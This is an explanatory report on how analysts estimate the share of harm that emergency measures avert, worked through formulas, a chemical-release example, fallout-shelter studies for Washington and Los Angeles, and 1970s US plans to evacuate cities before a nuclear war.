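# Estimating how much harm emergency response and containment can avert in a catastrophe

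## How averted harm is calculated

Governments try to prevent catastrophes and plan how to respond if one begins. Emergency planners build shelters, map evacuation routes, stock food and write rules for closing schools in an epidemic. Some of these measures protect people while a hazard runs its course. Others aim at containment, which means stopping an incident from spreading or continuing, for example by quarantining infected people or disconnecting machines when a computer system is out of control. An estimate of averted harm is usually given as the share of deaths, injuries or losses that a measure prevents. Planners use these estimates to choose between measures and to defend budgets. Analysts of catastrophic risk use them to judge how bad a disaster would be after people had done what they could to limit it.

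An estimate of averted harm compares what happens with a measure to what happens without it. At most one of these occurs, so the estimate can't be read directly from records. Epidemiologists, who study disease in populations, have worked on this comparison for decades under the names "prevented fraction" and "preventable fraction". Estimates of averted harm need both this work and related work by engineers and risk analysts on how to combine several uncertain quantities into one result without misleading themselves.

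### The averted share and its factors

The calculation starts from the baseline, H0, which is the harm to expect if nobody takes the measure. H1 is the harm with the response, including any harm that the response itself causes. The averted share is then

A = (H0 − H1) / H0

With a baseline of 1,000 deaths and 852 deaths after a response, A is 0.148, or about 15 percent. If the response kills more people than it saves, A is negative. An averted share is different from a survival rate. For example, American planners gave a survival figure of 80 percent for evacuating cities before a nuclear war, but calculating the averted share also requires knowing how many people would have survived without evacuating.

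For a disaster that has not happened, analysts have to build H1 up from parts, and it helps to split the averted share into factors:

A = r × c × t × e − k

A hypothetical accident shows what each factor does. A chemical plant explodes and releases a cloud of poisonous gas that would kill 1,000 people if there were no warning. The response measure is a phone alert telling people to go indoors and shut the windows.

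| Factor | Meaning | Invented value | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| r, reachable share | Share of the baseline harm that the measure could affect at all | 0.6 (the blast kills 400 people, the gas 600) | 600 deaths reachable |
| c, coverage | Share of the reachable harm that falls on people who get the alert and act on it | 0.5 | 300 |
| t, time left | Share of that harm still to come when the measure takes effect | 0.7 | 210 |
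| e, efficacy | Share of the remaining harm that the measure prevents | 0.8 | 168 deaths prevented |
| k, response-caused harm | Harm from the response itself, divided by H0 | 0.02 (20 people die in road accidents while fleeing) | 148 deaths averted, net |

The product, about 15 percent, is far below any of its four factors. A press release that gave only the 80 percent efficacy would be accurate, but most readers would overestimate the benefit more than fivefold.

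The product is also sensitive to small errors in its factors. If r, c, t and e are each a fifth lower, it falls to 0.8⁴, or 41 percent, of its original value. The alert then prevents 69 deaths instead of 168, the same 20 people die on the roads, and A drops to about 5 percent. If each factor is a fifth higher, A rises to about 33 percent. An error of a fifth is small for a guess about how people will behave in an emergency, and if one optimistic planner supplied all four numbers, the errors are probably in the same direction.

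Public-health analysts use a close relative of this formula. The Lives Saved Tool, a program for estimating what a health measure would achieve, takes the deaths at present coverage (N), the effectiveness of the measure (I), its present and target coverage (P0 and P1) and the fraction of deaths that the measure can affect (AF). *A cost-effectiveness analysis of maternal and neonatal health interventions in Ethiopia* gives the calculation:

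Deaths prevented = N × I × (P1 − P0) × AF / (1 − I × P0)

Here AF corresponds to r, I to e, and the change in coverage to c. The divisor corrects for existing coverage, which the gas example leaves out. If a quarter of the population already has the measure, the death count is already lower than it would be without it, and dividing by 1 − I × P0 restores the missing deaths. With 1,000 deaths, an AF of 0.6, effectiveness of 0.8 and a rise in coverage from 25 to 75 percent, the tool gives 300 deaths prevented, compared with 240 without the correction. The formula has no terms for the time left or for harm caused by the response. This matters little for a vaccination programme that runs for years, but either factor can decide the result in an emergency lasting hours.

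### When the factors move together

Multiplying the factors gives an exact result as long as each factor is conditional on the ones before it. This follows from a rule of probability given by Paté-Cornell (2025) in *Quantitative Risk Analysis*, that the chance of two events together is the chance of one times the chance of the other given the first. In the gas example, coverage has to mean coverage among people in the path of the cloud, not among everyone with a phone. Analysts often take coverage from one source and timing from another, average each over many kinds of disaster, and multiply the averages. This works only if coverage and timing are independent.

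Suppose that the plant can fail in two equally likely ways. In a slow leak, 80 percent of people act on the alert and 90 percent of the harm is still to come. In a sudden burst, those figures are 20 percent and 50 percent. The averages are 0.5 and 0.7, the same values as in the table, and they give an estimate of 15 percent of the harm averted. But the alert averts about 33 percent of the harm in the leak and about 3 percent in the burst, so the estimate describes neither accident. Suppose also that the baseline is 500 deaths for the leak and 1,500 for the burst. The alert then averts about 163 deaths in the leak and 42 in the burst, or 10 percent of the deaths across both accidents. A measure that averted 12 percent in each accident would save more people than the alert, even though it would look worse when compared with the 15 percent estimate.

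The weighting in that last step has a formal counterpart in epidemiology. Gonçalves and Suzuki (2026), in *Effect Modification and Its Impact on Preventable and Attributable Fractions*, prove that the preventable fraction for a whole population is an average of the fractions for its subgroups, weighted by each group's share of the cases rather than its share of the people. In their worked example, the highest-risk group makes up half of the participants but 66 percent of the cases, so it gets 66 percent of the weight. They recommend reporting the subgroups separately, and the leak and the burst are a good reason to do the same for disasters.

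The same problem arises in a similar formula used by American security agencies. *Definition of Risk*, a training text from FEMA, the US federal emergency agency, describes multiplying threat, vulnerability and consequence as a widely used approach. Cox (2008), in *Some Limitations of “Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence”*, objected that the product makes no adjustment for correlations among its parts. Brown and Cox (2011), in *Making Terrorism Risk Analysis Less Harmful and More Useful*, added that this omission can reverse the formula's ranking of priorities. A committee of the US National Academies largely agreed about terrorism. In the National Research Council's *Review of the Department of Homeland Security's Approach to Risk Analysis* (2010), it called the simple product inadequate for terrorism, but rated the department's models for floods, earthquakes and hurricanes, which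 use the same product, as near the state of the art. The committee also accepted that analysts can account for the correlations by using conditional distributions.

Feedback is harder to correct for. The committee's example is flood protection, which encourages people to build on the flood plain and so raises the damage from the flood that eventually gets through. The protection changes the baseline against which its benefit is measured. *What Does the Population Attributable Fraction Mean?* makes the same point about epidemiology, where the fraction shows how much disease would disappear, but only if nothing else changes.

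### Testing the result

Sensitivity analysis is the simplest check. The analyst changes a model's inputs and sees how much the result changes. In the gas example, suppose coverage could be anywhere from 0.2 to 0.8, while tests of buildings put efficacy between 0.7 and 0.9. Varying coverage across its range moves A from 5 to 25 percent, while varying efficacy moves it only from 13 to 17 percent. More building tests would therefore narrow the estimate very little, but a drill to find out how many people obey a phone alert would narrow it a lot.

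Changing one input at a time doesn't show what happens when several are wrong at once. Monte Carlo simulation does, by running the model thousands of times with every input drawn at random from a probability distribution, then measuring the spread of results. If r, c, t and e each vary independently within a quarter of their values in the table, with every value in that range equally likely, the average result stays at 15 percent, and nine runs in ten land between about 8 and 24 percent.

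That spread depends on the assumption that the four factors have no link. If they rise and fall together, because how well a city is run affects all of them, the average moves only to 17 percent, but nine in ten runs now fall between 4 and 36 percent. In *Dependence in probabilistic modeling, Dempster-Shafer theory, and probability bounds analysis*, a report for Sandia National Laboratories, Ferson, Nelsen and colleagues (2004) treat the neglect of such links as one of the common myths of risk analysis. An earlier paper had suggested that analysts could safely ignore small correlations when estimating averages. Ferson and his co-authors reply that people who study risk usually care more about the extremes, and that dependence can change these radically even where the measured correlation is zero. Their argument is the stronger one for catastrophes, since the bad extreme is the reason for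 having a plan.

The US Environmental Protection Agency's *Guiding Principles for Monte Carlo Analysis* (1997) advises the agency's assessors to discuss correlations openly and to try a range of assumed correlations where data are missing. It also advises them to publish the single-value estimate next to the simulated distribution. Comparing the two is useful for readers too, because a large gap usually means that somebody changed the data or the method between them. The document also warns that analysts typically know least about the extreme values of their inputs, so a smooth curve at the edge of the output may rest on little evidence.

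### Where the inputs come from

A simulation cannot improve the numbers that go into it, and those numbers come from four kinds of source.

The best estimates come from measurement in a real event, but it is seldom the event the analyst wants to know about. *Cost-effectiveness of a direct to beneficiary mobile communication programme*, a study of health messages sent to mothers' phones in India, took its coverage figures from a randomised trial in one state, Madhya Pradesh, and used them to estimate lives saved in 13 states. The measurement is sound, but applying it to other states is a judgement. Paté-Cornell calls such figures surrogate data. Her example is the first nuclear power plants, whose designers relied on experience with the reactors in US Navy submarines.

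When no past event is similar enough to use as a guide, analysts calculate the harm from physical models. For a reactor accident, Paté-Cornell describes estimating how much radioactive material escapes, where the weather carries it, and how many people are in the area it reaches. The casualty figures for fallout in Washington come from models of this sort. Analysts can use physics to calculate how fast gas seeps into a closed house, but not how many people will close their windows, so estimates of coverage tend to be weaker than estimates of efficacy.

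Paté-Cornell calls expert judgement "essential and controversial" and would confine experts to the parts of a problem in which they have real experience. One EPA regional office went further in *Use of Monte Carlo Simulation in Risk Assessments*, allowing professional judgement as a source of input distributions only as a last resort. The *Guiding Principles* warn that, without clear labelling, readers may mistake a distribution built from opinions for one built from hard data. Brown and Cox are more critical, citing research by the psychologist Philip Tetlock in which expert probabilities for political and military events did slightly worse than random guesses. Because that finding concerns what opponents and governments will do, it carries much less weight against an engineer's opinion of a pump she has maintained for ten years.

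A bare assumption is a value chosen without evidence because the calculation needs one. It does no damage if the analyst discloses it and shows how changing it affects the result. *Avoided and Avoidable Deaths with the Use of COVID-19 Convalescent Plasma* estimated the lives saved by a blood-plasma treatment in Italian hospitals. It used mortality reductions of 13, 23 and 44 percent from different studies, so its highest estimate is about 3.4 times its lowest. It then repeated the calculation as if every hospitalised patient had received plasma. Nobody had observed 100 percent coverage, and the study presents this result as potential lives saved, separate from its estimate of lives actually saved.

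Opinions and assumptions are unverified until someone checks them against observation. When an estimate is the product of several inputs, a single unverified input leaves the whole estimate unverified, however well measured the others are.

### Forecasts and retrospective estimates

A forecast for a future disaster has to estimate both H0 and H1. A retrospective estimate for a past disaster takes H1 from the death count and needs only the baseline, H0, but the averted share is very sensitive to that baseline. If 852 people died in the gas release, a baseline of 1,000 gives an averted share of 15 percent, a baseline of 900 gives 5 percent, and a baseline of 1,100 gives 23 percent. An error of a tenth in the baseline changes the averted share by more than half in either direction, and the National Research Council notes that uncertainty by a factor of 3 to 10 is not uncommon even in mature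 risk assessments.

Analysts estimate the baseline in various ways. *Economic evaluation of Health Extension Program packages in Ethiopia* studied a programme that sent health workers into communities. It took the coverage of health services in 2016 from a national survey and inferred from published impact studies what coverage would have been without the programme. A more common shortcut is to use the people the measure missed as the baseline. *Questions on causality and responsibility arising from an outbreak of Pseudomonas aeruginosa* points out that this kind of calculation assumes one group would have fared exactly like the other under the same conditions. But people who obey an alert may also be younger, better housed or further from the plant, and the calculation then attributes the effects of those differences to the measure.

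Past and future figures also measure different things, even when they come from the same data. In a hypothetical trial described by Gonçalves and Suzuki, half of the participants receive a preventive treatment. Their table implies that 303 of every 1,000 participants fall ill, compared with 372 if no one were treated and 234 if everyone were. The treatment therefore averted 69 of 372 cases, or 19 percent. Extending it to everyone would prevent another 69 cases, or 23 percent of the present 303, which is the preventable fraction as Gonçalves and Suzuki define it. Treating everyone rather than no one averts 37 percent. All three percentages are correct, but a reader who sees only "the treatment prevents 23 percent of cases" cannot tell which one is meant. The averted share defined above is always a share of the harm without the measure, so it corresponds to the 19 and 37 percent figures.

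Some studies make both kinds of estimate. *Lives Saved in Low- and Middle-Income Countries by Road Safety Initiatives* calculates lives saved up to 2018 from observed changes in behaviour on the roads, then projects annual savings to 2030. The projection needs a further assumption about how long the changes last.

Modellers of natural hazards regularly test their models by comparing what the models would have predicted for past events with what happened, and the National Research Council counts this among the reasons for trusting them. However, there are few test cases. Only about 20 river floods in the United States since 1900 had killed ten or more people, according to figures the council's committee cites. Even a good match confirms only the estimate of harm that occurred. The baseline, which is the harm that would have occurred without the response, cannot be observed, so confidence in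 an estimate of averted harm has to rest on whichever parts of the calculation someone has been able to check.

### From the averted share to risk

The averted share applies once a disaster has struck. To compare measures against disasters of different likelihood, analysts multiply:

expected harm averted = probability × baseline harm × averted share

If the chemical plant has a 10 percent chance of exploding during the life of the alert system, the expected saving is 0.1 × 1,000 × 0.148, or about 15 lives. All three numbers must apply to the same accident. Combining the baseline from the worst burst with the averted share from the mildest leak produces a large but meaningless figure. If several accidents are possible, the analyst multiplies the three numbers for each one and adds the results.

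Paté-Cornell considers this kind of expected value useful but insufficient, because many decision-makers care more about extreme losses than about the average. A town that could cope with a leak but not a burst needs separate results for the two accidents, because the figure of 15 lives doesn't show that the alert averts almost no harm in a burst.

The probability or the coverage is often so uncertain that multiplying the factors seems pointless. Analysts can instead calculate a break-even value, which is the level that an uncertain input must reach for the measure to be worth its cost. NOAA, the US weather and oceans agency, defines the method similarly, as finding the smallest value of the unquantified benefits that would cover the unquantified costs. Suppose that the alert system costs $30 million and that the town is willing to spend $5 million for each life saved. The system must then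 save six lives in expectation, which requires an averted share of 6 percent. With the other factors as in the table, coverage has to reach about 24 percent, so the town only has to judge whether about a quarter of its people would obey the alert. The town can also calculate a break-even probability. At 50 percent coverage, the system is worth buying if the chance of an explosion is above about 4 percent.

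## Fallout shelter after a 10-kiloton explosion in a city

In the first of the US Department of Homeland Security's fifteen disaster planning scenarios, terrorists set off a 10-kiloton nuclear bomb at ground level in a city, without warning. That yield equals 10,000 tons of TNT, about two-thirds of the Hiroshima bomb's. The blast, heat and initial radiation kill tens of thousands of people within about a minute. The explosion sucks up dust and debris, which mix with the bomb's radioactive products and come down as fallout over the following minutes and hours. People who go indoors after the flash can still escape much of the fallout, so the harm that sheltering can avert is the deaths from fallout, not those in the first minute.

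No city has ever experienced a nuclear explosion at ground level. Hiroshima and Nagasaki had no significant fallout because both bombs exploded high in the air, and the United States has only limited test data on small ground-level explosions. Both H0 and H1 therefore have to be estimated with a chain of models. In order, these estimate where the fallout lands and how strong it is, how much of its radiation buildings block, what people do, what dose they receive and how many die.

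### The fallout outdoors

*Key Response Planning* (2009), written for the Department of Homeland Security by Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, concludes that in many areas fallout does not typically form the long downwind cigar shape that Cold War planners often drew. The laboratory modeled fallout in Washington using the weather at noon on the fifteenth of each month of 2006 and got twelve different shapes. Winds several miles up often exceed 50 miles per hour and can blow across the wind at street level, so a person on the ground can't reliably tell from the cloud which way to run and has little hope of outrunning the fallout.

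The laboratory then analysed two cases in full, Washington with the weather of 23 May 2005 and Los Angeles with the weather of 15 July 2006. It divided each region into squares 100 or 250 metres wide and calculated the population and radiation for each. Two days of weather are a small sample, and the laboratory calls its results informative but not definitive.

Fallout is most dangerous when it is fresh. In the Washington case, the dose rate outside the Capitol, 1.6 miles from the explosion, peaks after about ten minutes at over 1,600 rem per hour. The rem is a unit of radiation dose to the body, and 300 rem over a short period kills 30 to 50 percent of healthy adults who get no treatment. The dose rate falls to 130 rem per hour after two hours and to 3 rem per hour after two days. These figures fit the standard approximation that the dose rate is proportional to t^−1.2, where t is the time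 since the explosion. Science News' *In a nuclear attack, there's no avoiding the brutal math* calls this approximation the 7-10 rule, because radiation falls to about a tenth after seven hours.

About 55 percent of the potential exposure comes in the first hour, so the time factor t in the averted share is only about 0.45 for someone who takes an hour to get indoors.

### What buildings block

A building's protection factor is the radiation exposure outside it divided by the exposure inside. At a factor of 10, which federal guidance treats as adequate, people inside receive a tenth of the outdoor dose. Most published values date from the Cold War, but *Improvised Nuclear Device Technical Basis* (Buddemeier, Stewart and Valentine, 2013) gives newer calculations for modern buildings.

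| Place | Cold War value | Newer calculation |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicle | 1.7–2 | 1.2 |
| Light house, above ground | 2–3 (wood frame) | 2–4 (vinyl siding, two storeys) |
| Basement of a house | 10–20 | 22–46 (vinyl siding, two storeys) |
| Office building | 100 or more in the core of a large one | 8–126 on the ground floor of a three-storey one |

Both clear changes in the newer calculation favour basements over cars. A car lets through about 83 percent of the dose, up from 50 to 60 percent in the old calculation, and a basement lets through 2 to 5 percent, down from 5 to 10. The regional model that Buddemeier and colleagues describe sorts a region's buildings into 36 types and counts the people in each, but it still took its protection factors from a 1977 handbook, so its maps probably underrate the protection that house basements give.

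The regional model compares people staying where they are, moving to the best spot in their building, and moving to the best building in the neighbourhood. On a working day, most people in a city centre may already have adequate shelter. In residential areas most do not, but the majority can reach it by moving within their building. Using a baseline in which everyone stands in the street would overstate the shelter plan's benefit, because it would count protection that office workers already have.

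### From shelter to dose

The total dose is the dose in the shelter plus the dose on the way out. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory calculated both for people at the Capitol who shelter for an hour and then walk out of the fallout area at 1.9 miles per hour, a pace that allows for rubble. They would receive 45 rem walking north and 78 rem walking south, because the fallout extends further south. The laboratory used the average, 62 rem.

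| Shelter for the first hour | In shelter (rem) | Walking out (rem) | Total (rem) | Death rate without treatment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office core, factor 100 | 8 | 62 | 70 | under 5% |
| Shallow basement, factor 10 | 80 | 62 | 142 | under 5% |
| Light house, factor 3 | 268 | 62 | 330 | at least 30–50% |
| None, one hour outdoors | – | – | 727 | at least 95% |

The death rates come from the laboratory's table for healthy adults, and they rise steeply between 200 and 600 rem. Moving from the light house to the shallow basement cuts the dose by 57 percent but the risk of death by about nine-tenths. Ten miles downwind, a person who stays outdoors for a whole day receives 190 rem, a dose that kills about one untreated adult in twenty. The same basement blocks the same share of radiation there but saves hardly anyone, because few would have died without it. Multiplying the percentage reduction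 in dose by the share of people who shelter therefore gives the wrong estimate of lives saved in both places.

How long to stay in a shelter depends mainly on how good it is. Dillon (2022), in *Products to Support Shelter-Evacuation Decision Making in the Event of a Nuclear Detonation*, gives a formula:

best time to leave ≈ 1.2 × evacuation dose / dose rate in the shelter

The formula follows from the decay of the fallout. Let R be the outdoor dose rate and P the protection factor, and suppose the walk out gives the same dose as w hours outside the shelter. At T hours after the explosion, waiting longer adds shelter dose at a rate of R/P and reduces the dose from the coming walk at a rate of 1.2wR/T. The best time to leave is when the two rates are equal, at T = 1.2 × P × w. At the Capitol, walking out after an hour gives a dose of 62 rem, and the outdoor rate is then about 300 rem per hour,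 so w is about 0.21 hours. The best time to leave is therefore 45 minutes for a protection factor of 3, two and a half hours for a factor of 10 and 25 hours for a factor of 100. Livermore's block-by-block model gave 45 minutes, two and a quarter hours and one day.

### Deaths in Washington

In 2010, Lawrence Wein, Youngsoo Choi and Sylvie Denuit of Stanford University estimated the deaths from a bomb on the National Mall in Washington at ten on a weekday morning. They combined a fallout model with a model of traffic leaving the city. In their model, about 80,000 people die from the immediate effects. About 360,000 survivors have no vehicle, and 42,600 of them die if they all flee at once on foot. Sheltering in basements, or near the middle of large buildings, saves about a third of those 42,600. Among survivors who have a vehicle, 54,600 die if 10 percent shelter in a basement and the rest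 drive away, and 23,100 die if 90 percent shelter.

The worst cases add up to 97,200 fallout deaths. The best cases add up to 51,500, with 28,400 among people without vehicles and 23,100 among people with them. The difference is 45,700 deaths, but the share averted depends on which deaths are counted in the total.

| Deaths counted | Worst case | Best case | Averted share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survivors without a vehicle | 42,600 | 28,400 | 33% |
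| Survivors with a vehicle | 54,600 | 23,100 | 58% |
| All fallout deaths | 97,200 | 51,500 | 47% |
| All deaths, including 80,000 immediate ones | 177,200 | 131,500 | 26% |

All four percentages describe the same plan. The 47 percent is the share of the fallout problem that shelters solve. The 26 percent is the share of the full death toll that they avert, so it is the one to use when estimating how bad such an attack would be after people had done what they could. It equals the 47 percent multiplied by the reachable share r, which is 97,200 / 177,200, or 55 percent. Someone who multiplied the full death toll of 177,200 by 47 percent would credit shelters with saving about 83,000 lives, nearly twice the model's actual result.

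The 58 percent is the effect of raising the share of people with vehicles who shelter from 10 percent in the worst case to 90 percent in the best case. A plan that raised the share by less would avert less. Because some people already shelter in the worst case, it isn't quite a baseline without the measure.

Published accounts of the study give larger savings. Stanford GSB's *A Study Calls for Sheltering-in-Place in the Event of Nuclear Attack* (2010), a news item from the university's business school, compares the 23,100 deaths with 77,000. The higher figure does not match the study's other results, since it is far above the 54,600 deaths at 10 percent sheltering, and extending a straight line through the study's two points gives only about 58,500 deaths when nobody shelters. The news item gives no scenario for the figure. Using 77,000 as the baseline would raise the share of deaths averted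 among people with vehicles from 58 to 70 percent, so it is safer to leave it out.

Wein (2010), in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* five months before the paper appeared, gave rounder figures of 20,000 to 40,000 deaths among pedestrians and 20,000 to 60,000 among people in vehicles. He put the saving at 60,000 lives, or 60 percent of the fallout deaths and a third of all deaths. Most of the gap between 60,000 and 45,700 comes from his low figure for pedestrians, because saving a third of 42,600 people would leave about 28,000 dead rather than 20,000.

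According to Stanford GSB, the researchers were more confident in their advice to shelter than in their estimates of deaths. This is reasonable, because a different wind would change the number of deaths under both plans but would seldom make driving through fallout in a traffic jam safer than sitting in a basement. The ranking of the two plans can therefore be right even if the percentage is badly wrong. The percentage is also specific to Washington. The researchers expected sheltering to save many more lives in New York, where the fallout would affect nearly ten times as many people, there are more tall buildings to shelter in, and few roads lead out.

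Medical care adds little in the model. Antibiotics and transfusions could in principle save about 10,000 people, but Wein considers such care practically impossible after an attack. Fire could reduce the benefit of sheltering. Livermore expects many small fires near the explosion, which might spread into areas where people are sheltering, and it lists the start and spread of fire among the effects that scientists understand least. If people die in a burning building because officials told them to stay indoors, their deaths would count as harm caused by the response, k in the formula.

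### Whether people would stay indoors

Coverage is the input with the weakest evidence. Wein cites the reactor accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, when officials told about 3,500 people near the plant to leave and some 200,000 left. He also cites a 2007 survey about a "dirty bomb", an ordinary explosive that scatters radioactive material. In that survey, 65 percent of people said they would leave if the government gave no advice, and 39 percent said they would leave even if it advised them not to.

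Neither case is a nuclear explosion. The people around Three Mile Island had working roads and no rubble, and the survey recorded intentions, not behaviour. But the survey allows a rough test of the Washington result. The test assumes that the survey's results hold for people with and without vehicles, that everybody who stays goes to a basement, and that deaths change linearly between the study's cases. Under these assumptions, official advice raises sheltering from 35 to 61 percent and reduces fallout deaths from about 82,400 to 68,500. This averts about 14,000 deaths, or 17 percent of the fallout deaths and 9 percent of all deaths.

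The straight line is a simplification. Wein's traffic calculations suggest that even a small share of people driving away against advice would trap everyone on the roads, so the risk to one driver depends on what the other drivers do. In that case, coverage and efficacy are not independent. A more basic problem is that the advice may not reach people. UPMC Center for Health Security's *Rad Resilient City Initiative*, a preparedness checklist for American cities, warns that damage to phone lines, cell towers and electronics would make it difficult or impossible to send warnings to the areas that most need them. It recommends teaching people beforehand what to do, and Wein also calls for an aggressive public education campaign. The 17 percent figure assumes that people receive the advice, so it may still be too high. It's also a share of a lower baseline, in which a third of people shelter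 without any advice.

### When to leave a poor shelter

People in a car or a wooden house without a basement have a harder choice, because a better building may be close by. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory advises sheltering for at least the first hour unless there is a fire or another immediate threat. The expert panel behind the city checklist proposed a "1 minute, 1 hour, 1 day" sequence, in which people take shelter within a minute, move from a poor shelter to a better one after an hour, and prepare to evacuate after a day.

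Michael Dillon, an atmospheric scientist at Livermore, proposed moving sooner in a 2014 paper, *Determining optimal fallout shelter times following a nuclear detonation*. He recommended that people in a poor shelter move immediately if an adequate one is within five minutes, and no later than 30 minutes after the explosion if it is up to 15 minutes away. The reasoning is the same as for evacuation. Going outdoors adds dose at the full outdoor rate, but the better shelter reduces dose for as long as the person stays there, and that reduction shrinks as the fallout decays.

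The table below uses a simple calculation to show where the two sets of advice differ under conditions like those at the Capitol. It assumes that all the fallout arrives ten minutes after the explosion, and that the dose rate is 300 rem per hour at one hour and decays as t^−1.2. The person starts in a house with a protection factor of 2, moves to a basement with a factor of 10, and stays there until a day after the explosion.

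| Decision | Basement 5 minutes away | Basement 15 minutes away |
|---|---|---|
| Never move | 680 rem | 680 rem |
| Leave at once | 140 rem | 290 rem |
| Leave at 30 minutes | 350 rem | 430 rem |
| Leave at one hour | 420 rem | 450 rem |

For the distant basement, waiting half an hour or an hour before leaving makes little difference. If the first house has a protection factor of 3, an hour is slightly better, at about 345 rem compared with 355. For the nearby basement, somebody who leaves at once arrives before the fallout does, and waiting an hour triples the dose, from one that few people die of to one that kills many. Livermore's advice covers this case, since it includes seeking the best shelter within reach before the fallout arrives. The two rules therefore conflict less than they appear to, but a public message reduced to "wait an hour" would lead to deaths where good basements are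 close.

Dillon's rule is hard to apply because, according to Science News, a person is unlikely to know enough after the fallout starts coming down to work out whether moving would help. Buddemeier and colleagues accept that moving between shelters can reduce the risk for the most exposed people, but they warn that it complicates decisions and rank it below the simple instruction to get inside immediately. Dust may hide the street, and rubble slows walking. If the five-minute walk in the table took half an hour, leaving at once would give about 520 rem and leaving after an hour about 500, so leaving at once would no longer have an advantage. The arithmetic behind Dillon's rule is correct, but the rule's practical value depends on whether people know in advance where the nearest good basement is.

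Leaving the area altogether helps fewer people. Sandia National Laboratories' 2009 study of Los Angeles, *Analysis of sheltering and evacuation strategies for an urban nuclear detonation scenario*, found that only a relatively small fraction of the total urban population would gain much from even a well-informed evacuation. Wein says that only a tiny fraction would be better off leaving, and that these people won't know who they are when they have to decide.

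Most people in a metropolitan area are never in dangerous fallout, so a small fraction of the total population can be a large fraction of those in poor shelters where the fallout is heaviest. Sandia National Laboratories found that a well-timed evacuation could substantially reduce the dose for people in these poor shelters, but called evacuation risky because of uncertainty about where the fallout lies and which routes are safe. In Livermore's Los Angeles case, the people who do best by leaving immediately live about half a mile from the edge of the fallout, and they would have to know in the first few minutes where that edge would be.

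### Lives and casualties in Los Angeles

The largest figure in circulation for fallout shelters is in the introduction to the city checklist, which states that "280,000 lives could be saved" if everyone at risk in Los Angeles quickly went into a shallow basement or somewhere equally protective. The checklist later describes the 280,000 as people who would receive enough radiation to "sicken or kill them". The figure therefore counts casualties, which Livermore defines as injuries plus deaths, and the checklist does not give a separate number for deaths.

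The detailed results also show how much the figure depends on the baseline, which assumes that everyone in the dangerous zone spends the first 24 hours outdoors. In a poor shelter with a protection factor of 3, such as a small house, 160,000 of the 280,000 people avoid significant exposure. With a factor of 10, 240,000 avoid it, and the other 40,000 become very sick but survive. With a factor of 50 or more, nobody receives a significant dose.

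Very few people would stay outdoors for a day after a nuclear explosion, and the UPMC Center for Health Security itself cites studies showing that Americans spend almost 90 percent of their time in enclosed buildings. With everyone in a small house as the baseline, there are 120,000 casualties. Sheltering in a shallow basement then prevents 80,000 casualties instead of 240,000, and the share averted falls from 86 to 67 percent. A realistic baseline would include a mix of protection levels, with many office workers already well protected.

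Dillon's 2014 paper estimates that rapid, adequate shelter could save 10,000 to 100,000 people from fatal exposure after a single small explosion in any major urban area. The Washington model's estimate of 45,700 lives saved is in the middle of that range. The Los Angeles figure doesn't show that the range is too low, because it counts illnesses as well as deaths and uses a baseline in which nobody goes indoors.

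In a 2022 report for the Defense Department's Defense Threat Reduction Agency, Dillon estimates that response strategies in the first hours to days, including organised evacuation and medical help as well as shelter, could save more than 100,000 lives. This is higher than the earlier estimate, but it covers more than shelter. The report also describes how the military unit that would support civil authorities after an attack made its evacuation recommendations at the time. Staff compared, by hand, the dose from staying in place with the dose from leaving along a small number of routes, and gave only limited consideration to the protection that buildings provide.

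Dillon proposes replacing this with maps of shelter quality, evacuation priority and population. People in dangerous fallout who have no adequate shelter within 15 minutes would be among the first to leave, and the others would wait until the best time for their shelter. The maps would use newly calculated protection factors for American buildings. His minimum inputs for the radiation hazard are outdoor dose rates, the number and location of people, building protection, and evacuation routes with their capacities. He does not list the share of people who will stay indoors when told to, although he notes that people leaving on their own would change the population maps.

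## Evacuation plans for a US–Soviet nuclear war

Fallout shelters can't save people near the explosion, because the blast and heat kill them first. In the 1970s, American civil defence planners worked on a way to save those people too, by evacuating cities before an attack. Under this plan, called crisis relocation, city dwellers would move to small towns and farms over several days as tension with the Soviet Union rose, leaving the cities mostly empty. On paper, this could prevent most of the deaths in a nuclear war, and officials claimed that 80 percent of Americans would survive.

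### The plan

Cost was one reason for choosing evacuation. The Defense Civil Preparedness Agency (DCPA), the Pentagon office then in charge of civil defence, had concluded by 1974 that the country could not afford underground blast shelters in the areas most at risk. It also expected a crisis before any attack, which would give people time to leave. Radar warning of a missile launch would come far too late for an evacuation. In February 1975 the Secretary of Defense, James Schlesinger, told Congress that in an all-out attack, evacuating the big cities could save some 70 million more lives than sheltering people where they were.

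The plan later grew to cover 150 million people, who would leave about 400 high-risk areas for some 2,000 host areas at least 50 miles away. These figures come from *President Reagan's Civil Defense Program* (1982), a critique of the plan by the Center for Defense Information. Evacuating some areas would take at least three days, and evacuating large cities would take at least a week. On arrival, evacuees would pile earth against public buildings to keep out radiation, or dig their own shelters.

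By 1981 planners had finished plans for about 100 of the high-risk areas, most of them small. *The Last Picture Show* (Zuckerman, 1982) describes instructions in the Plattsburgh, New York, phone book on which highway to take and what to bring, including soap, tools, credit cards and wills. Under a prototype plan for New York City, people would have left at times set by their ZIP codes, licence plates and birth dates.

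FEMA, which had taken over civil defence by then, asserted that 80 percent of the population would survive a major attack after an evacuation, compared with 40 percent without one. By those figures, evacuation would avert two-thirds of the deaths, reducing them from 60 to 20 percent of the population.

### The origin of the 80 percent

Many writers trace the 80 percent to CRP-2B, a hypothetical Soviet attack. The primary document is *Survival of the Relocated Population of the U.S. After a Nuclear Attack*, a June 1976 report from Oak Ridge National Laboratory by Haaland, Chester and Wigner. It attributes the hypothetical attack to the Defense Civil Preparedness Agency (DCPA) and other defence planners, who supplied it for the report. Some writers mistakenly call CRP-2B a FEMA study, probably because FEMA, created in 1979, absorbed the DCPA.

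The attack consists of 1,444 weapons with a total yield of 6,559 megatons, about 650,000 times that of the terrorist bomb in the previous section. The targets are military bases, industry and cities of 50,000 people or more. If everyone stayed at home, about 125 million people would be in areas where the blast exceeds 2 pounds per square inch (psi), and 58 million in areas where it exceeds 15 psi.

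The DCPA also told the laboratory to assume that the country had carried out its relocation plans and that people had fallout protection and used it. The laboratory's task was to work out how to keep the survivors alive from about a day after the attack until a few weeks or months later, mainly by limiting their exposure to radiation and shipping them grain. It did not set out to estimate how many people would survive the attack.

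The report's survival figure rests on two assumptions: that 80 percent of the people in every high-risk area would move, and that nearly everyone who moved would survive. A DCPA computer program used the first assumption to assign people to host areas. It meant that 89.6 million people would move and 22.4 million, about 11 percent of the 1970 population, would stay behind. The other 90 percent or so would be far from the blast and, in the laboratory's words, "would therefore survive through the attack period." If only half had moved, the same arithmetic would have given 72 percent survival.

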